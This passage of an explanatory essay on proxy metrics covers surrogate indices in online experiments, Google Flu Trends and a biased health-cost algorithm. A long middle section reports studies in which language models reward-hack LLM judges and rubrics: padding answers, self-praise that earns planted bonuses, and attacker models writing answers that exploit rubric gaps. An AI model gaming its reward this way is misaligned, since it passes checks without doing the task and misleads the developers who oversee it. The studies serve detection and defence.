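| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Launch decisions based on the index agree with the direct measurement on 948 of the 1,000 arms, compared with 900 if the company launched nothing. In the other 52 arms, relying on the index means missing 35 good versions and launching 17 that are not good.

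This example may also explain an inconsistency in the published figures. The index showed no significant effect in 86.5% of arms and direct measurement showed none in 79%, so their results must have differed in at least 7.5% of arms. The reported 95% agreement is therefore impossible if positive, negative and null results are counted separately, but plausible if it covers only the decision whether to launch.

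The index never recommended launching an arm that had a significant negative effect after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that running more of the shorter tests can make up for their lower recall. A company would need about 53% more two-week tests to find the same gains, and it could run up to four times as many if it had enough ideas of the same quality.

The 63-day result is noisy, so even a second 63-day test would not have confirmed every launch. But the 14-day and 63-day figures are more likely to agree because they come from the same members and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. A two-week index would probably agree less well with an outcome measured a year later.

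### Noise shared by past experiments

A company with hundreds of past tests can also use them to choose its metric. It plots each test's effect on a short-term measure, such as viewing in the first week, against its effect on a long-term one, such as staying subscribed. A strong relationship suggests that treatments that raise the first also raise the second. This method seems much safer than learning from ordinary user records, but it can still mislead.

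One arm of a test may, by chance, contain slightly more enthusiastic viewers. They watch more in the first week and are also more likely to stay, so the treatment will seem to have improved both viewing and retention even if it did nothing. Across many tests, these chance differences create a correlation between the estimated effects that is unrelated to the treatments, a problem called correlated measurement error. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a simple demonstration in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. Reshuffling users between the arms at random removes any treatment effects, but the estimated effects on the two measures still move together.

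Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, express the problem as

expected covariance of estimated effects = Λ + (4/n)Ω.

Λ is the covariance of the true effects, Ω is the covariance of the measures among individual users, and n is the number of people in each test. Suppose many of the treatments make headlines more sensational, which raises clicks but drives people away, so Λ is −1 in some unit. Active users both click more and stay longer, which adds 3 to the observed covariance in tests of one million people. The observed covariance is then +2, and clicks seem to indicate loyalty. In tests of ten million people, this noise adds only 0.3, so the observed covariance is −0.7, which has the right sign. Running ten times as many tests of one million people would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate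 of +2.

Bibaut and colleagues, who worked at Netflix, offer three ways to remove the noise:

- Estimate Ω from the company's whole user base, where there is plenty of data, and subtract (4/n)Ω from the observed covariance. This assumes that the noise is the same in every test.
- Compare each person's result with the treatment effect estimated from everyone else in the test. Different people's accidents are independent, so only the real effect remains on average. This "jackknife" allows the noise to differ between tests but requires much more computation.
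- Rescale the data so that the noise is equally large in every direction, then fit a line that allows for errors in both measures. This is a version of an econometric method called limited information maximum likelihood. In simulations it was the most precise of the methods tested if the treatment worked entirely through the short-term measures, but it could be badly wrong otherwise.

The researchers applied the subtraction method to 96 comparisons at Netflix. Without the correction, the slope between short-term and long-term effects was about 50% steeper with one million people per test than with 15 million, although the treatments were the same. Subtraction reduced the median bias in the covariance by about 63%. That bias was measured against the method's own estimate from the full-sized tests, so the result shows that the correction makes small tests agree better with large ones, but it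 doesn't establish that the large-test estimates were right.

Treatments can also affect the outcome without going through the indicator, and subtracting the noise doesn't remove these effects. If they are unrelated to the effects on the indicator, subtraction still recovers how much of a treatment's benefit passes through the indicator, but a new treatment may have other benefits or harms that the metric leaves out.

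### Choosing a launch rule

In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested metrics by whether they led to good decisions. They used 123 past Netflix tests to estimate how much the company's main long-term measure would have improved if every launch decision had followed a given rule.

Adding up the measured gains of the winning arms overstates the total gain, because some arms won partly by luck. Chou and colleagues therefore divided the users in each test into groups. They used all but one group to pick the winner and measured its gain on the remaining group, whose data had not influenced the choice. They repeated this until every group had been held out.

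The existing rule launched the arm with the largest significant gain on an established short-term metric. One alternative used only a new metric, built by the methods of Bibaut and colleagues, and the other accepted a significant result on either the new metric or the old one. Both alternatives did better than the existing rule. The combined rule did far better than the new metric alone on the uncorrected totals, but the two did about equally well on the split-sample totals.

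The combined rule would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Chou and colleagues had also tried several other rules. Splitting the users corrects for luck in choosing arms, but the estimate could still reflect luck in choosing among the rules. Adoption was still reasonable because the possible gain was large and the change required few resources.

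### Treatments that continue

Unlike a job-training course, which ends, a new road layout or search page stays in place and keeps affecting people after the short-term measurements. The ordinary surrogate index misses these later effects. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, a study of the Chinese social network WeChat, extends the method by predicting one week at a time. It uses the latest measurements to predict the next week's measurements under continued treatment, then uses those predictions to predict the week after.

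The study tested its method on two changes to WeChat's search page. In a seven-week trial with 1.3 million users, the effect on searching rose quickly and then levelled off. Using data from only the first two weeks, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 in the last week, and the measured effect was 1.278. In a 20-week trial with 3.6 million users, the effect showed no clear decline for seven weeks and then fell steadily, so a two-week test would have missed the decline. WeChat did not launch that change.

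The new method had clearly less bias than assuming that the early effect would continue, for every length of early data reported in the main results. But errors in one week's prediction carry over to the next, and the method's mean squared error was higher in five of the six comparisons. Assuming that the early effect will continue is therefore usually better if a company wants the smallest typical error, although this can't predict a rise or fall in the effect.

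### Reversals and new interventions

Sigerson and colleagues report a similar view from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants generally found that the short-term effect on the outcome itself was hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-term effect. They also thought that effects rarely change sign over time, so the surrogate paradox may be uncommon on these platforms. But systematic public evidence is scarce, and the known reversals tend to involve content quality. When Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

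The size of an effect can also change long after a normal test ends. In a 21-month trial of advertising on the music service Pandora, effects after one year could be more than twice those after two months. The trial's results were also compared with estimates of long-term effects based on ordinary user records. Even with detailed statistical controls, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

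Long trials can show how well an index worked for the treatments they tested, but the choice of treatments limits what can be concluded about others. Companies usually stop harmful tests early, so they know more about how indices perform for good changes than for bad ones. Most workshop participants also thought that an index works well only for treatments of the same kind as those it was learned from. An index learned from changes to notifications, for example, could be very misleading about changes to ranking.

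The past treatments were also mostly meant to improve a service or people's lives, not to raise an index. One participant gave an example of what can happen when the aim is to raise the index. Suppose past tests show that treatments that increase users' activity on day 7 also increase it on day 60. A team that knows this could send every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the past tests would not show whether activity on day 60 would rise too, because their treatments had not raised day-7 activity in this way.

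## Experiments that train a system on the metric

Researchers can also study deliberate attempts to raise a metric. They train an AI system to maximise one score, the training score, and keep a more trusted reference score out of the training. At regular intervals, they test the current version of the system on a fixed set of questions and plot both scores. If both rise, the system is probably improving. If the training score keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls, the system is reward hacking, which means raising its score in ways that do not serve the goal.

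The reference score does not have to be perfect. A constant bias would shift its curve up or down but could not make it fall while the training score rises, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout*. However, an error that grows as the system changes could cause such a fall.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold model

The precedent for this design is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They tested how far developers can optimise a language model against a learned reward model before the results get worse. Having people rate every version would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller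 reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score roughly followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how useful the small reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly it fails. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models were more robust.

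Because the "true" score came from a model, the researchers could measure it as often as they liked. But the experiment shows how a small model's imitation of a larger model's scoring breaks down, not how either model's scores relate to what people want. If both models had given high scores to confident falsehoods, both curves would have risen together.

### Training on a rubric

A reward model gives a score without reasons. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, many developers now have an LLM judge apply a rubric instead. In May 2026, the data company Scale AI published a detailed test of this practice, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection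 generated by language models, so the training score was an automatically chosen metric.

For each criterion the judge decides whether the answer meets it (g = 1) or not (g = 0). With w for a criterion's weight, the reward is

R = [Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights] / Σ |w|.

Suppose a rubric on chest pain gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for listing three warning signs and −5 for stating a wrong dose, with the last item scored as 5 points for avoiding the error. An answer that advises an ambulance, lists no signs and states no wrong dose scores (10 + 0 + 5)/20 = 0.75. With a wrong dose, it scores 0.5. The model answers every question 16 times, and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the average of those 16.

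Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with two judges. They compared each judge with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics and instructions but were not used in the training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

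Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where N is 1 for a newly credited criterion and J is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
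| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly gained credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points, so the effect was not limited to the small model.

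Some wrong credits would appear even without exploitation, because the model's answers vary between checkpoints and an inconsistent judge will credit some criteria for the first time by accident. These accidents also make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The rise alone would therefore be ambiguous evidence of exploitation, but the runs with the strong judge had no such rise, and the reference score is also evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score continued to climb.

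As a separate check, GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 was neither a training judge nor a panel member.

| Training judge | Before training | Highest score | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Strong | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

The paper says that the model trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss calculated from the published scores is 19%. With either figure, the model remained well above its starting level by this measure, although much of the training effort was wasted.

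The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of the new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Each setting also had only one training run.

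Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the study tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and computed how probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. A small gap between the two conditions means that the model already writes as it would with the rubric in view. Within each of the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak judge, the training score could not serve as a warning, since it was highest at or near the end of training.

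In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.25 on the medical questions without seeing the rubric and 0.75 when it could see it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. Much of a rubric score therefore seems to depend on knowing which points the rubric happens to include.

### Judges that misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake, using language models to describe and classify them. Three kinds were about equally common:

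- **Partial credit treated as full (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them. For example, it must explain three separate items, and the judge accepts an answer that mentions several without explaining each.
- **Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion also requires.
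- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic, or names a related concept, but does not make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The model produced more and more answers of the kind that judges already tended to overrate, and apparently did not find new ways to mislead them. Developers could therefore check for these mistakes before training by giving the judge deliberately incomplete or vague answers and seeing whether it credits them.

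### Criteria missing from the list

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this on 500 medical questions. They had the same three panel models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge, once using the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

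The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults made up only 8.6%. Although the reward formula allows negative weights, the training rubrics had none. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

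Such an imbalance is hard to avoid in a rubric, because its writer can list the facts an answer should include but not all the ways it could mislead. Conciseness, which competes directly with completeness, fell the most. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

As answers to a given question met more of the rubric, they also made more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more false claims (0.18). The share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.03). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more, but a patient who acts on one of those mistakes could still be harmed. These are correlations from a single run, and the study did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

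No person took part in this comparison, and the assessors were given some criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That description closely matches the trained model's weakness. Assessors with other instructions might have scored long answers higher.

The preference was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower than the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 points on the other questions. Mahmoud and colleagues call the smaller effects on HealthBench consistent with its more balanced rubrics, but the rubrics can't explain this difference, because the assessors saw no rubric and the model was trained on different ones. A more likely reason is that training lengthened the model's answers less on these questions,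 by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

Misread criteria and missing criteria need different tests and different fixes. Giving two judges the same rubric reveals misreading, while giving the same judges a task with and without the rubric reveals omissions. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A better judge could not prevent most of the remaining fall, because even a judge that reads the rubric perfectly can't mark an answer down for a fault the rubric doesn't list.

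### Planting a known flaw in the judge

LLM judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced reward hacking with a bias they added themselves, rather than repeating Scale AI's runs. They took an LLM judge's ordinary score as the reference, added 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and trained Qwen3-4B on the sum.

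Reward hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of feature and training data, but at very different times. Wang and colleagues explain the timing with an odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer has it.

| Feature with a bonus | Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
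| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

If a feature is as common in good answers as in poor ones, training on quality doesn't suppress it, and the model soon learns to earn the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary score worked against it for hundreds of steps. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but models may first learn to exploit the flaws that look most like quality, and short training runs may not reveal the others.

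Late discovery did not reduce the harm. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and one trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, lower than before training. But a flat bonus for one feature is cruder than the biases of a real judge, so these figures do not indicate how much damage to expect in practice.

The study also introduced an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for when hacking began, without knowing which feature carried the bonus. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total. Simpler monitors, which read each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent only reports the hacking, and the developers still have to repair the reward.

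### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* offers one such repair, which is to remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The software scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time.

Suppose one answer leads the others by four points on a single criterion, and another leads them by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. In general, the variance of an answer's lead is f(1 − f) Σ w²δ², where f is the chance of dropping a criterion, w is the criterion's weight, and δ is the answer's lead on it. Dropout therefore makes the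 training signal noisier for answers that rely on one criterion than for answers that lead on several. The paper offers this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established explanation of its results.

The training judge was again GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the reference score on two other benchmarks. These are the results for the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters:

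| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest reference score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the later scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science without requiring more judging. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. But dropout barely changed the highest scores, and it slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it.

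A developer who has a reference score can do better by stopping training early than by using dropout. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5, ten points above the dropout run's later average. Dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't tell where the peak is. The reference judge also used lists of criteria, so the experiment could not detect a decline in qualities that those lists omit.

### Attacking a rubric before using it

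Developers can also look for weaknesses in a metric before training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to point this out. A language model writes a rubric for each task, and another model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. The rubric fails if that answer scores at least as high as an honest one and breaks prepared rules about what the evidence allows.

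One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very weak data on hospital patients. A rubric written by the model Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, even though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug has no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

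Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main comparison, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49% for three models. Chance could easily explain the first two drops, and the third is also doubtful after allowing for three comparisons. Rubrics based directly on the prepared rules failed on none of the 45 tasks, so a sound rubric is possible for them.

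Rubric quality also varies from one attempt to the next. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that held. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that the same model's next rubric will hold.

The success rate depends heavily on which model classifies the answers as breaking the rules or not. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, it was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues could not establish which rate was most accurate. They also did not train any system on the rubrics. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a model in training receives only its scores but gets far more attempts, so the rates do not predict how often training would find the same weaknesses.

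*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still there. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds. In one example, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia received full marks under the original rubric, and the repaired rubric added a check on the city's location.

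The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy was 71.7% when a model only described possible defects and didn't write an answer that exploited them, so writing the concrete attacks helped. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria on one set of tests, up from 4.4.

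The study then trained three small models on the rubrics, and the repaired ones gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These comparisons are not all independent, because several score the same answers with and without a correction for length or style. Some margins were very small, such as a win rate of 42.4% against 42.2%. However, the repaired rubrics came first in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the models did not win simply by writing more. The paper calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike the Scale AI study, it does not track a training score and a reference score through the run. The method also relies on a language model to recognise defects, so any defect the model misses will stay in the rubric.

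### Fitting a rubric to real outcomes

Known outcomes are more reliable than another model's opinion. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests and a program checks whether the final database is correct. Its method, RubricForge, shows a language model the cases that a judge got wrong, together with the true results, and asks it to rewrite the judge's rubric. One rewritten criterion required the agent to have actually completed the request.

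On 62 new cases, 52 of which were failures, the judge wrongly passed 9 failures with a generic rubric and 6 with the fitted one. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as "roughly half" as often. The two rubrics gave different verdicts in only three cases, all favouring the fitted rubric. If the rubrics were equally accurate, three differences would all favour the same one by chance one time in four.

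Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most because they let a broken agent through, whereas a false fail only leads to a retry. This is reasonable for a final check, but a judge could avoid false passes by failing everything. With either rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 real successes. Six of the eight cases it passed with the fitted rubric were failures, so training an agent on its verdicts would mostly reinforce failures. The reported experiments use the rubric only for judging, not for training.

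### An airline agent tuned on a generated metric

The most encouraging result also comes from τ-bench, where Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics, their system for generating and weighting criteria, to improve an airline assistant. They used 25 tasks for training and another 25 for testing. The assistant attempted each training task eight times, and AutoMetrics fitted its metric to the true results of these 200 attempts. The resulting metric combined two rubrics and a single criterion.

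An optimiser called GEPA then repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its score on the training tasks. In one version the score was the generated metric, and in the other it was τ-bench's check of the database, a verifiable reward. After 2,000 attempts, the researchers measured success on the 25 test tasks with the database check, averaging over five trials.

| Score used for tuning | Success on test tasks |
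|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 0.60 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.68 ± 0.11 |
| Generated metric | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

The gain over the original agent was statistically significant. The reference score here is an actual outcome rather than another model's rating, so this experiment tests the goal better than any of the rubric-training experiments above. A generated metric might even have an advantage over the database check, because its judges output reasons that an optimiser can use, while the check returns only success or failure.

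However, with 25 tasks, each task counts for 4 percentage points, so the generated metric's lead over the verifiable reward is one task and its gain over the original agent is three. The margins of error cover differences between the five trials but not the choice of tasks. With 25 different tasks, a success rate near 70% could easily be up to 9 points higher or lower. The comparison between the versions is more reliable, since all of them were tested on the same tasks, but it can't show that the generated metric is as good as the verifiable reward in general.

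The metric was also not independent of the verifiable reward, because Ryan and colleagues had fitted it to that reward on the same training tasks. They say that human ratings could replace the reward where outcomes can't be verified automatically. Human ratings would contain more errors than a database check, so a metric fitted to them might work less well.

The airline trial also applied only mild optimisation. GEPA made 2,000 attempts and changed the agent's instructions, not the model itself. Scale AI's medical runs changed the model's parameters and used about a million graded answers (12,519 questions, 16 answers each, five times over). GEPA learns more from each attempt, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference in optimisation pressure is probably large. Scores in the medical run with the weak judge also improved at first by every measure, and the results on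 heavy-tailed errors show that a metric can work well in a moderate search and fail in a harder one. Neither study shows how a generated metric would fare on real outcomes under heavy optimisation, because the airline trial, which had a real outcome as its reference, optimised little, and the Scale AI study used only other models as its reference.

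## Records from deployed systems

Some automatically chosen metrics have been used for years on real patients and users, and a few of their failures are documented in detail. Unlike most of the training experiments, these records include real outcomes. They are poor evidence of how common failure is, because people mostly investigate a metric after something has gone wrong. For example, Rush University Medical Center analysed the hospital star ratings when it was about to lose two stars. A hospital about to gain two would have had little reason to do the same.

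### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from its users' searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures came out one to two weeks late. Google's estimates lagged by about a day.

An algorithm chose the indicator. Google's engineers gave it weekly counts for 50 million common searches, along with the CDC's figures for nine regions from 2003 to 2007. For each search term the algorithm fitted

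logit(I) = α logit(Q) + ε,

where I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the term's share of all searches, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and ε is the error. It ranked the terms by how well they predicted weeks left out of the fit, then combined as many of the top terms as gave the best predictions. The result was an index of 45 terms.

To guard against chance matches, the engineers tested the finished index on 42 later weeks that they had not used in the selection. Its correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across the regions.

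Luck alone could not have produced such a close match. If all 50 million series had been random numbers, the best would have correlated at a little under 0.5 with one region's 128 weeks of data. But many real searches rise every winter, as flu does. "High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 terms, though not the final 45, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The 128 weeks covered only four winters, and the 42 test weeks added one more. A term that merely followed the calendar could have passed every test, including the one on new data, because the same seasonal pattern continued there.

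In 2009 the H1N1 swine flu spread outside the usual season, and the index missed it. Google revised the model that year, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. Anyone could see the gap because the CDC kept publishing the numbers the index was meant to predict.

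Three main explanations for these errors fit different parts of the record. Poorly chosen terms probably explain the failure in 2009, since an index that partly detects winter will miss an epidemic in another season. They explain the later errors less well, because such an index should be too high in mild seasons and too low in severe ones, but this one was too high for two years.

Alarming news coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu, as Google's engineers had warned in 2008. Such searches could account for much of the error in the winter of 2012–13, but the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier.

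The third explanation is that Google changed its search engine. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold might then search for flu, which would raise the index even if flu had not increased. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the index's errors. This fits the explanation, but Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders could not check whether the affected searches were among them. The timing is also weak evidence, because Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would have begun soon after some change.

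The algorithm picked search terms that partly followed the seasons, and the relationship between searches and illness then drifted. These explanations don't involve Goodhart's law, because nobody was trying to raise the index.

The index still contained useful information, although its average error in the later period was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from older CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined the two and corrected for recent errors had the lowest average error, 0.232. Google announced some further changes in October 2013. Yang, Santillana and Kou later proposed ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data") in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, so the model does not rely on search data alone.

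### A health algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

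The tool's maker chose each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the outcome to predict. The algorithm then fitted its weights to a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital treated the score as a measure of how much care a patient needed. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for its care programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

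At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

An accuracy check on the stated target would not have found this. One common check is whether people with the same score R go on to have the same average outcome Y in both groups:

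E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

Black and white patients with similar scores had roughly similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

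If each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a white patient but only $1,600 for a Black patient, a perfect forecast of costs gives the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. A better algorithm or more data would not help, because the forecast is already exact. In the industry's own comparison of ten leading tools, the Society of Actuaries also judged them by how well they predicted costs, so the comparison could not have revealed this problem.

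Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, including laboratory results. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access to a commercial product.

A simulation removed the gap to show how it had affected selection. It replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available to an algorithm in advance. The simulation also gave every freed place to a Black patient, even if an equally sick white patient was below the cut-off.

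A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and tested them on held-out patients. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
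| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the selected group was nearly twice as high with the third target as with the first. The third model's group also had 41% more of the chronic conditions than the first model's group and accounted for 27% less of the costs.

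The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count probably still understates the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones the programme would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding those patients requires estimating the programme's effect on each person, whereas health systems assume that people with the greatest needs will benefit most.

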